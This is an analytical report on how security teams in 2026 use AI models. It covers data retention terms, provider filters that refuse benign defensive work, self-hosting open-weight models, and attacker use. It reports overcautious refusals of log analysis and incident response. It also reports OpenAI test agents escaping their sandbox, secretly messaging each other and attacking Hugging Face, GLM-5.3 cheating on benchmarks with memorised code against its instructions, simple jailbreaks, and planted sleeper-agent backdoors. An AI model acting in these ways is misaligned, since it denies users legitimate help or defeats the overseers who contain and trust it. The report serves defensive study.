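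Even these customers could not keep prompts and answers on their own servers until late November, about five and a half months after the June rule, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

Even large customers didn't get every concession they wanted. Palantir and the utility wanted a ZDR guarantee that Anthropic could not revoke, and the utility dropped its test because Anthropic refused. 李 notes that Anthropic also kept the right to cancel the option of storing data with the customer. The risk of losing these terms may explain why companies were still restricting Fable in mid-September, two weeks after Anthropic offered the exemption. A utility that builds a model into its grid operations can't easily remove it if the terms change, so a temporary exemption is worth much less to it than to a team that reviews code one project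 at a time.

Big customers also hold private knowledge that Anthropic and OpenAI need to make their models better at specialised work such as lending, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). A major financial firm, a large utility and an enterprise software company each turned down requests for data, partly because companies fear helping a future competitor. These requests are separate from the logs that Anthropic keeps to detect misuse, but a bank with years of lending decisions can negotiate over the data and the logs together.

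A credit union or a town council has no such leverage. It has too little data to interest a laboratory and spends too little for a salesperson to notice if it leaves. The private system that Microsoft offered would cost millions of dollars over several years. Small organisations have to accept the published terms or apply for an exception that Anthropic may refuse.

But many small organisations lost little in June, because they had never had ZDR. They more often lack skilled staff. In the Forum's survey, 46% of small organisations reported a shortage of security skills, compared with 29% of large ones. The barrier that large companies fought over therefore mostly affected large companies, and the deal they reached does little about skills, price or the checks for verified access.

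Smaller firms could still benefit if the new terms become standard. Anthropic said it aimed to make EFS broadly available in the autumn, but the system was still in beta in early December.

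## Refusals of legitimate security work

A company that accepts a provider's data terms can still have legitimate security requests refused. The refusal may come from the model, which its developer has trained to turn down harmful requests, or from one of the provider's automated filters. A provider can loosen a filter, or switch it off for a trusted customer, without retraining the model.

### Requests from a student competition

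*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect running systems from professional attackers. The requests went to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3, all from 2024, which refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

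The refusal rate depended heavily on the kind of work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means tightening a computer's settings to give attackers fewer ways in. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis and 18.9% about incident response, but none about log analysis. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

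The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for a list of set phrases. The list includes obvious ones such as "I'm unable to", but also "could be used for", so a helpful answer explaining that an open port could be used for remote login would count as a refusal.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program had flagged half of them as refusals, while the researchers judged that 35% were. Together with the reported 80% agreement, these figures imply that about 35 of the 100 flagged answers weren't refusals, and about five of the 100 unflagged ones were.

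Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their rates are upper bounds doesn't follow for the overall rate of 12%, which may be about right. Unflagged answers far outnumber flagged ones in the full set, so if the same error rates hold there, about 100 false alarms and 100 missed refusals would roughly cancel out. The rates for particular kinds of work are less certain, especially the rate for hardening, because advice about it is full of warnings about what an attacker could do. That category may also be small, since seven refusals in 16 requests would give its 43.8% rate.

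### Whether claiming authorisation backfires

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students signalled that they had permission, for instance by writing that they were on the "blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of other requests.

But students chose when to mention their role, and they had more reason to do so when asking for a password-guessing tool than when asking about firewall settings. The requests with a signal were therefore probably riskier to begin with, and the models may have reacted to the task rather than the claim. The researchers also identified signals by keywords, including "defender", so a question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, could count as a claim of authorisation.

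The highest rate in the study, 50%, is for requests with both an attack word and a signal. The published percentages imply there were only about ten such requests.

To separate the effect of the claim from that of the task, the researchers had a model reword the refused requests, removing the claim but keeping the technical content. The group's refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claim itself matters, because the tasks stayed the same. The evidence is still weak, because the group had roughly 130 requests and the drop represents about ten changed answers.

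Models also answer differently from one attempt to the next, and some refused requests would have been answered if sent again. The researchers reworded only refused requests, so the refusal rate could fall but not rise. A fairer test would also have sent those requests again unchanged, for comparison.

One of the refused requests was for a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. It was meant for training a competition team, which is a legitimate purpose, but the refusal is understandable because the model had no way to verify the competition.

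### Filters on the models of 2026

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much newer models on 430 known flaws. Each model had three separate tasks for each flaw: find and explain it, write a proof of concept (an input that shows the flaw is real, for example by crashing the program), and write an exploit.

Three security experts rated each proof of concept from one to four by how close it would bring someone to a working attack. The researchers treated all analysis and any proof of concept rated one or two as safe. They thought a model should refuse to produce any rated higher.

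Seven of the ten models were hosted. Five of those seven refused every request for an exploit or a proof of concept, and so refused between 28% and 62% of safe requests. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of the five, mostly because of a blanket rule. It helped with all but five of the 430 analysis requests, which asked the model only to find and explain a flaw, and refused everything else. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate and also refused almost half of the analysis requests.

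Opus 5.5 refused some kinds of requests much more often than others. The published success rates imply that it helped with nearly all of the 190 analysis requests whose answers the researchers could check automatically, but only about one in seven of the others. The checkable requests named the files to search and asked for a structured finding. Most of the others came with a running copy of the vulnerable service that the model could probe. Defenders may get further by asking narrow questions about particular files, although the two groups also contained different kinds of software.

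When Opus 5.5 refuses a request, the filter usually passes it to an older model, Opus 5, so the user is rarely left with nothing. The researchers stopped the test at this handoff and counted it as a refusal.

Filters and these handovers accounted for 99.5% of the hosted models' refusals. Campbell and colleagues recommend training models to judge intent better, but this would prevent few of these refusals unless providers also changed their filters.

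Some filters acted late. Opus 4.8 had used about 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal, and GPT-5.6 Terra 367,000, while GPT-6 Astra almost always refused at once. A late refusal wastes a defender's time and money, and it may not stop an attacker. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in the workspace.

Saebo and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test of claimed identity. They gave five models the same 50 tasks with and without an introduction, such as a statement that the user worked on the software's security team. Opus 5.5 helped with 39 of 73 safe requests when there was no introduction, and with 27 to 37 when there was one, depending on which introduction was used. Three models hardly changed, and GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help with risky requests. Each test ran only once, so small differences mean little,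 but the results don't suggest that honest defenders gain much by explaining themselves.

The benchmark doesn't cover incident response, compare ordinary accounts with verified ones, or include Fable. Filters also change quickly. According to Waxell, a software vendor, Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from Fable 5.1's cyber filters than from Fable 5's. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to look for flaws, but not to write exploits for them. The 60% figure is an average over coding sessions, so a malware analyst's experience could be quite different.

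### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

The 2024 models did not refuse any log analysis in the student competition. Hugging Face's logs from July 2026 were a harder case because they were full of the intruder's code.

According to Hugging Face, the intruder got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. The company's AI system for sorting alarms raised the alert.

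Providers' filters blocked the security team's first attempts to analyse the logs with hosted models. The disclosure doesn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 44% of them on a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The intruder had cut its traffic into pieces, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. A simple search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after reproducing the key.

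The team ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware and used it to undo the scrambling, decode the malicious code and build a tool for browsing the events. The team counted it as a second benefit that the credentials in the logs never left its company's systems.

This incident shows that filters can block real incident response, but not how often they do. It is also unclear how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the switch took, but it finished the work in hours even with the switch. The intruder was inside the network for days for a different reason. noze reports that several security tools had raised signals, but the company's systems failed to connect them.

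Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch models, since its business is hosting open-weight ones. A hospital that met the same refusals might have had to read the logs by hand. The case doesn't show how OpenAI's models would have responded to a vetted user, because OpenAI added Hugging Face to its verified access programme only after the intrusion.

The intruders were OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals and without the filters it applies to customers. The models broke out of the test environment and searched for the test's solutions.

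METR, an independent evaluator, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

In this case, the attacker was unrestricted and the defender was restricted, but a laboratory had created that difference by removing its own safeguards.

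### Why filters confuse defenders with attackers

An analyst who pastes in malware and asks what it does may send the same text as a criminal trying to understand a rival's tool. A filter that checks only the text can at best estimate how often such requests come from attackers.

Suppose a fraction p of them do. Let H be the harm from helping an attacker once, and B the benefit of helping a defender once. Refusing is then better on average when:

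pH > (1 − p)B

If helping an attacker does 1,000 times as much harm as helping an honest user does good, the provider should refuse when more than about one in 1,000 such requests comes from an attacker. Near that threshold, refusing would still be right on these assumptions, even though almost every refusal would affect an honest user. But nobody knows precisely how large the harm and benefit are, or what share of requests comes from attackers.

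Claiming to be a defender helps a user's case only if honest users make the claim at a higher rate than attackers do. If 10% of defenders mention their job in a security request and 30% of attackers pretend to have such a job, the claim triples the odds that the user is an attacker. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned something like this, because people who try to trick them often pose as security researchers. Verified access relies instead on evidence that an attacker can't simply type.

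People also disagree about which security work is safe. In Saebo and colleagues' study, pairs of experts who rated the same proof of concept disagreed about its safety in about 18% of comparisons.

### Judging requests by their content

Since stated intent is unreliable, a filter could ignore it and judge what the answer would do. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. The UK AI Security Institute partly funded the work.

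The main example is a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them, and delete the last day's activity logs. Three leading models refused one version of this request and carried out another that differed only in its opening words. The table gives the experts' ratings, which don't depend on the opening words.

| Property | What it measures | Rating of the example |
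|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | The harm if an attacker finished the job | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer would supply | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve a user's security | Limited |
| Expected frequency | How often honest users ask for this | Low |

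Small changes to a request can increase how much the model would contribute to an attack. Scanning a private program for common flaws contributes minimally. If the user also asks for an exploit, the contribution becomes meaningful. If the user then asks the model to find vulnerable targets online and run the exploit against them, the model would be automating nearly the whole attack.

The ratings can also separate requests that standard catalogues of attack techniques treat alike. For example, the paper includes two requests for help making software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. The experts rated the Windows request as common and low-risk because many Windows programs do this for ordinary reasons. They rated the Cisco request as uncommon and medium-risk, partly because security software is less likely to notice an intruder there.

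A provider then sets a rule that combines the ratings. The strictest rule in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Hugging Face's work would probably have passed even this rule. The experts rated a similar task, searching a network log for signs of intrusion, as having a significant defensive benefit. But the filter would need to evaluate what the team was asking for, not just detect the malicious code in the attached log.

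Linder and colleagues concede that someone still has to assign the ratings. Their human experts sometimes disagreed, and a real filter would have to rate requests automatically within moments. An attacker can also split a job into harmless-looking requests, each of which would pass. Providers cite the same weakness when they argue for keeping logs. The framework is plausible but unproven, because the paper illustrates it with selected requests and doesn't measure how often a filter built on it would make mistakes.

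### Whether refusals cost more than they save

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, calls the time defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". When a model refuses, the analyst goes back to doing the work by hand, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

Cisco Talos accepts that the restrictions on hosted models were once worth tolerating, because those models were far ahead of the alternatives. It argues that providers have since tightened the filters on their newest models, while open-weight models have closed most of the gap in ability. Defenders who put up with the restrictions therefore get little extra in return.

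Cisco Talos gives no refusal rates to support this, but it advises security teams to measure their own. The rate can determine which model is more useful. For example, if a hosted model succeeds at 78% of the requests it accepts and an open-weight model succeeds at 65% of all requests, the hosted model completes more requests overall only if it refuses fewer than one in six.

Saebo and colleagues' results partly support the argument. When they counted refusals as failures, the three open-weight models each completed 62% to 68% of safe requests, more than any hosted model. But Opus 5.5 succeeded at 78% of the safe requests it accepted, and when the researchers counted only the least dangerous proofs of concept as safe, it overtook one of the open-weight models, by 66% to 63%. A hosted model may still be better for a team that mainly wants flaws found and explained, though not for one that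 needs proofs of concept if the model refuses to write any.

Teams also don't have to choose only one model. Cisco Talos describes a gateway that detects a refusal and sends the same request to a model the team controls. A refusal would then delay an analyst briefly rather than for an afternoon, at least on teams that can maintain a second model.

Providers acknowledge that they block honest users. Anthropic deliberately over-blocks within what it calls a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It sorts cyber requests into four categories.

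- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filters should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as exploit development and authorised attacks on a client's systems. Anthropic planned to block these on Fable 5 until it could better limit them to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests, but still to block a large fraction.
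- Benign uses, which the filters should allow. Anthropic's list includes log analysis, incident response and reverse engineering of malware.

Hugging Face's investigation consisted of these benign uses, so the block was a mistake by Anthropic's own standard. A wide margin makes such mistakes more likely.

The case for accepting such mistakes is that filters stop some attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. However, the researchers work for Anthropic and were comparing a competitor's product with their company's own, and a determined attacker can do better than simple tricks.

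The case for the filter is also weaker because attackers whom Claude refuses can use GLM-5.3 instead. In Commey's terms, the filter then mainly stops opportunists, because a criminal group that can run its own model has a substitute.

Anthropic's policy partly allows for this. Anthropic tries to stop Fable from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find, but wants to allow searches for flaws that many models can find. It illustrates the principle with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A trick that made a model reveal the flaw just before then would have been very dangerous, but the same trick would not help attackers today, because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic applies this principle consistently, it will have to keep loosening its filters as open-weight models improve. Otherwise it will keep refusing defenders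 help that attackers can get from those models.

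## Running a model on one's own hardware

A security team that runs an open-weight model itself is not subject to providers' filters and retention rules. But it must supply its own machines, staff and safeguards, and accept a model some months behind the best hosted ones. Other arrangements give the customer less control than this but more than an ordinary account with Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Four degrees of control

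Many companies use closed models through their own cloud accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The prompts go to a company that already holds the customer's files, but that company's computers still read them, and the model's developer still sets the terms. Cloud accounts also did not protect customers from the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that government users in allied countries were among those who lost access.

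A developer can instead install a closed model in a government data centre, or in one with no outside connection. Google began selling its Gemini models for disconnected sites in August 2025. Prompts stay on site, and nobody can switch the model off remotely, although a licence can expire. But staff have to install each new version by hand, and the developer decides which models to offer this way. A developer that insists on monitoring for misuse has a reason to withhold its strongest models from sites it can't monitor.

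A customer can run an open-weight model by renting whole machines or by paying a hosting company per token. Cisco Talos lists Baseten, Together AI, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry as services that can run a model the customer chooses without adding their own refusals. It warns that dedicated capacity is often scarce, and that shared machines can bring back the filters and data-sharing concerns the customer wanted to avoid.

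Some hosts offer zero data retention (ZDR). According to *How far behind are open models*, people who test Chinese models on private questions may use such hosts to keep the questions secret. A bank could therefore get ZDR on an open-weight model without buying hardware. The article adds that some hosts may serve a degraded version of the model, so the bank should test the host's copy as well as the model.

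An organisation that runs a model on its own hardware does not need to share its data with outsiders, and the model changes only when the organisation changes it. Cisco Talos notes that buying the chips can take months.

| Arrangement | Who can see the data | Who can change or withdraw the model | Examples on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model in a cloud account | Cloud company, and the developer under some terms | Developer, cloud company or government | Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds |
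| Closed model in a disconnected data centre | The site's operator | Operator; the developer through its licence | Gemini on Google's disconnected systems |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | Customer; the host could technically read it | Customer, though the host can end the rental | GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 on rented accelerators |
| Open-weight model on owned machines | Customer | Customer | The same models, downloaded |

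### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability. It had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models in two ways.

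The first test has 70 short tasks, ranging from tasks a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

The second test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI has few such networks, so it treats this result as weaker evidence.

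CAISI, a US government testing centre, reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's, but its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in general work.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of different cyber tests into one score. In October, GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model, at 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Lee and Barry (2026) derived the lag in their title, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, from this comparison. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

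The two groups seem to count differently, so Epoch's figure doesn't show that the gap had widened since July. AISI counted the months between the releases of two matching models, while Epoch appears to have counted back from October. GLM-5.3 had launched by mid-August, so by AISI's method its lag would be roughly four to five months. Epoch's count is more useful to a buyer, who wants to know how old the best available substitute is today.

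The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones. Memorization may also inflate the scores. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that it had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized in training. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. A bank's private code was presumably never in the training data, so GLM-5.3 may do worse on it.

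Models also improve unevenly, so a lag in months doesn't show how far behind a model is in capability. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart, but Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview, partly because of a better harness. A team running GLM-5.2 in July did not yet have a model at Mythos Preview's level.

The same was true of a team with Kimi K3, a much larger model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the same month. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 finished the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. However, the testers had switched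 off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got those results.

In June, Uren (2026) had already argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had closed the gap. The test of Kimi K3 suggests that this claim was premature. The claim was much closer to the truth by September, when Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own.

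All of these tests measure attack skills. They say less about repair, which Heldt and colleagues found can improve at a different rate.

### When the developer removes hacking skills

In October, Moonshot took another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to fears that AI could greatly increase hacking.

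The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still completed 81% of tasks, compared with 33% for its predecessor, so a defender who upgraded gained far more than they lost from the removal.

A developer can't lift this kind of safeguard for trusted defenders as it can a filter. Anthropic can relax a filter for a hospital whose identity it has checked, but Moonshot can't give the hospital a fuller version of weights it never published. The hospital could train the model further on attack material, but few security teams could do that with a model of about three trillion parameters. The safeguard is intended to work this way, because a criminal group would face the same difficulty. Running a model privately removes the provider's control over how it is used, but the developer has still decided what it learned.

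### Which tasks need the newest model

Much everyday security work probably doesn't need a frontier model. Sorting alarms, searching logs, explaining known malware and ranking patches depend more on access to the organisation's data than on a model's ability to invent attacks. Hugging Face reconstructed its July intrusion with GLM 5.2, which was already months behind the frontier. For these tasks, a slightly older model that can read every log is more useful than a better one that the organisation's lawyers won't allow to read them.

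Kimi K3, however, produced no working exploits on the V8 test, so it would not have helped a team that needed one to prove that a browser flaw was dangerous. The strongest models also have an advantage in an authorised attack on a whole network, because one failed step can end the attempt. In the simulated attack that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the top American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, while Kimi K3 completed 17.

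Searching one's own code for unknown flaws falls in between, and the choice of model depends on who is likely to attack. If the attackers run GLM-5.3, a defender who also runs it will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis suggests that this overlap helps the defender. If the attackers have something like Mythos 5.2, a defender using an older model could miss the most dangerous flaws.

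Commey allows for these differences by defining a substitute as adequate only for a particular capability. For example, a model can be an adequate substitute for a frontier model in finding flaws but not in reconstructing an intrusion.

An organisation can also use both a hosted model and one it controls. Much of a typical company's software consists of open-source components, which it can send to the hosted model without revealing any secrets. It can send its own code, logs and list of unpatched machines only to the model it controls. Nvidia divided its general work between Fable and its own models in a similar way.

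### What the hardware costs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. It is divided into 896 "experts", 16 of which handle any given token. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts. The whole model takes up about 1.56 terabytes.

Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. According to Hyperstack, which rents out these chips, the reason is efficiency, because the model serves many users faster when a large group of chips can exchange data quickly.

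At an illustrative $3 per accelerator-hour, the rent for a year is:

64 × 8,760 hours × $3 = $1,681,920

Rates differ by chip and contract. Each extra dollar per hour adds about $561,000 to the total, so a rate of $5 per hour would bring the bill to $2.8 million.

AISI paid about $85 for a run of up to 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so $1.7 million would buy nearly 20,000 such runs. That is 85 cents per million tokens, while Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million for new text, so most of the tokens must have been the same text reread at a lower price. A job with more new text would cost more through a provider, so it would take fewer runs to justify a cluster.

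Few security teams need 64 accelerators. Moonshot has not published a minimum, and Northflank (2026), another hosting company, notes that the requirement depends on prompt length and the number of simultaneous users, among other things. AMD (2026) ran the model on eight of its own MI355X chips, which have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. *Kimi K3* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, suggests using two Nvidia H200 machines, which usually hold eight chips each.

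| Set-up | Accelerators | Yearly rent at $3 an hour | Number of $85 runs for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's recommendation for Kimi K3 | 64 | $1,681,920 | 19,787 |
| Two H200 machines | 16 | $420,480 | 4,947 |
| AMD's test machine | 8 | $210,240 | 2,473 |
| A small model on one chip | 1 | $26,280 | 309 |

The same rate for every row is a simplification, since an MI355X and an H200 don't rent for the same price.

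Staff can cost more than the chips. If two engineers keep the smallest Kimi K3 set-up running, at $200,000 each including overheads, the yearly total rises from $210,000 to $610,000. That would pay for about 7,200 runs at AISI's price, so the team would need to do about 20 runs a day, every day of the year, to break even.

The machine might not manage that many, because it would have to process almost 23,000 tokens a second without a break. A server can keep its results in memory to avoid reprocessing text it has already read, but Hyperstack notes that Kimi K3's design makes this harder. AMD aimed to get the model working rather than to reach its top speed.

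Idle time matters even more, because the rent is the same whether or not the chips are working. A team that needed 500 runs a year would pay a provider $42,500, or $85 per run. On Moonshot's recommended cluster, each run would cost over $3,300 in rent alone.

Renting only when necessary avoids this expense. Sixteen accelerators for a three-day investigation would cost $3,456 at the same rate. But a team responding to an intrusion may find that no machines are free, and downloading 1.56 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours. The team should therefore store a copy of the model and reserve machines in advance.

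Buying hardware is cheaper than renting it only if the hardware is used steadily. A hypothetical eight-chip machine that cost $500,000 and lasted four years would cost $125,000 a year plus perhaps $16,000 for electricity, about a third less than renting. But a better model might come out in the second year and be too large to run on the machine.

GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that led Epoch's cyber ranking in October, is smaller than Kimi K3 and needs far less hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on four H200 chips, which would rent for about $105,000 a year. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 reportedly had 744 billion parameters, and even a model of that size would need only the eight chips in one machine.

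Ordinary desktop hardware can also run useful models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips match the performance of frontier models within a year. The finding covers general ability rather than security. Still, a water utility could use such a model to sort its alarms for the price of a good computer, if its one IT manager had time to set it up. Compressing a larger model can also make it fit on a smaller machine, usually with some loss of quality.

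For most organisations that can't accept Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms, paying a host per token is cheaper than any of these set-ups. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. Those estimates use the developers' own prices, but a bank that bought directly from either developer would be sending its data to a Chinese company. Hosts elsewhere may charge more.

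These costs also lengthen the lag. In Commey's model, a defender has a substitute only when it has the weights, hardware and staff. If an open model matches closed models released four to seven months earlier, and a hospital then needs five months to approve, buy and install machines, the model will be nine to twelve months behind when the hospital first uses it. The delay should be shorter the next time, since the hospital will already have the machines.

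### What the owner has to protect

Rob Gregory of Optiv described running a private model to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility". The model's owner takes over the work a hosting provider would otherwise do, including patching servers, filtering requests and watching for stolen accounts.

The software that serves the model can have security flaws. In April 2025 the makers of vLLM fixed a critical one that let anyone who could reach certain network ports run code on the server. It affected only installations with one optional component. Such a flaw could expose sensitive data, because a server that a security team uses for incident response may hold logs, passwords and descriptions of unpatched vulnerabilities. A company that already takes weeks to install patches will probably be slow to patch this software too. The safest course is to keep the server off the public internet.

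The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. This is convenient for a malware analyst, but an intruder who reaches the server also gets a capable hacking assistant inside the network. The company needs its own rules about who may use the model and its own records of what they ask.

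Models sometimes break their instructions as well. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Pogorelec quotes Irregular's advice that organisations test how reliably a model keeps to its limits before giving it more access. An agent that ignores a rule in a test might also ignore an instruction to leave a hospital's live systems alone, so technical limits on what the agent can reach are safer than written instructions.

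Hidden behaviour in the weights is the hardest risk to assess, because weights are numbers that nobody can read the way an engineer reads source code. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment shows that hidden behaviour of this kind is possible, not that any model on sale contains it.

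The danger depends on the task. A model that only reads logs on a machine with no outside connection can mislead an analyst but can't send anything out. A model that writes patches could add a flaw to the company's own software, so people and separate tools should check its code. Code from a closed model should get the same checks, since the customer can't examine that model's weights either.

### Chinese models and American alternatives

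The strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, which rules them out for some defenders. *Red Lines* (2026), an American national security report, counts at least seven Chinese developers of capable systems and calls those systems a serious and growing threat to the United States.

Objections to a model can depend on where it runs as well as where it comes from. In February 2025 Australia told its government agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their devices. Much of the concern about such services is that they send users' data to China. A model that a bank downloads and runs on its own server can't send data out unless the surrounding software allows it. The model could still have hidden behaviour, and a rule or contract may exclude a developer's products wherever they run. A defence contractor may therefore have to refuse GLM-5.3 even if its engineers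 consider it safe.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable hedge against losing access to American models than people commonly assume, but also more politically exposed. A government could forbid their use, or a developer could stop releasing them. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Nobody can take back a copy that a hospital has already downloaded, but that copy will fall further behind newer models each month if no successor is released.

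Licences matter too, especially for security companies that serve small clients. GLM-5.3 has the MIT licence, which allows commercial use with almost no conditions, so a company could build it into a scanner without the separate approval that Anthropic and OpenAI require. According to Lambda, Kimi K3 has a custom licence with a clause about selling the model as a service, so a company that wants to offer it to clients should read the terms first.

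Organisations that can't use Chinese models can use American ones, though these are probably less capable. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single accelerator, which would rent for about $26,000 a year at the rate above. But it was over a year old when Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability. A bank that would otherwise read its logs by hand could still gain from an older model. However, American weights are no easier to inspect than Chinese ones, and the bank would need the same checks on any code the model writes.

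## Which models attackers use and what limits them

Attackers can also run open-weight models, without waiting for legal or purchasing approval. But in the best-documented attacks of 2026, they mostly used hosted models, above all Anthropic's Claude. They ignored the terms that restrict defenders, but they lost accounts to bans, and Anthropic has not reported any of them hacking with its strongest models.

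### From one espionage campaign to many kinds of attacker

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) described attackers as using AI to speed up old methods, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. A month later, Anthropic published a case in which AI had carried out most of the attack. According to a summary by the security company CYFIRMA, *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* (2025), a China-aligned group used a commercial coding tool to attack nearly thirty organisations and broke into several.

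Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes state services, criminals and lone activists all using AI in attacks. Other investigators found similar cases. The security company CrowdStrike studied four groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which cites WIRED. Google described one case in May, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), and another in November, which is summarised in Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) covers a case that Microsoft reported.

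| Attacker | Model | Outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group linked to Russian foreign intelligence | Hosted Claude | Targeted over 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Anthropic's investigators |
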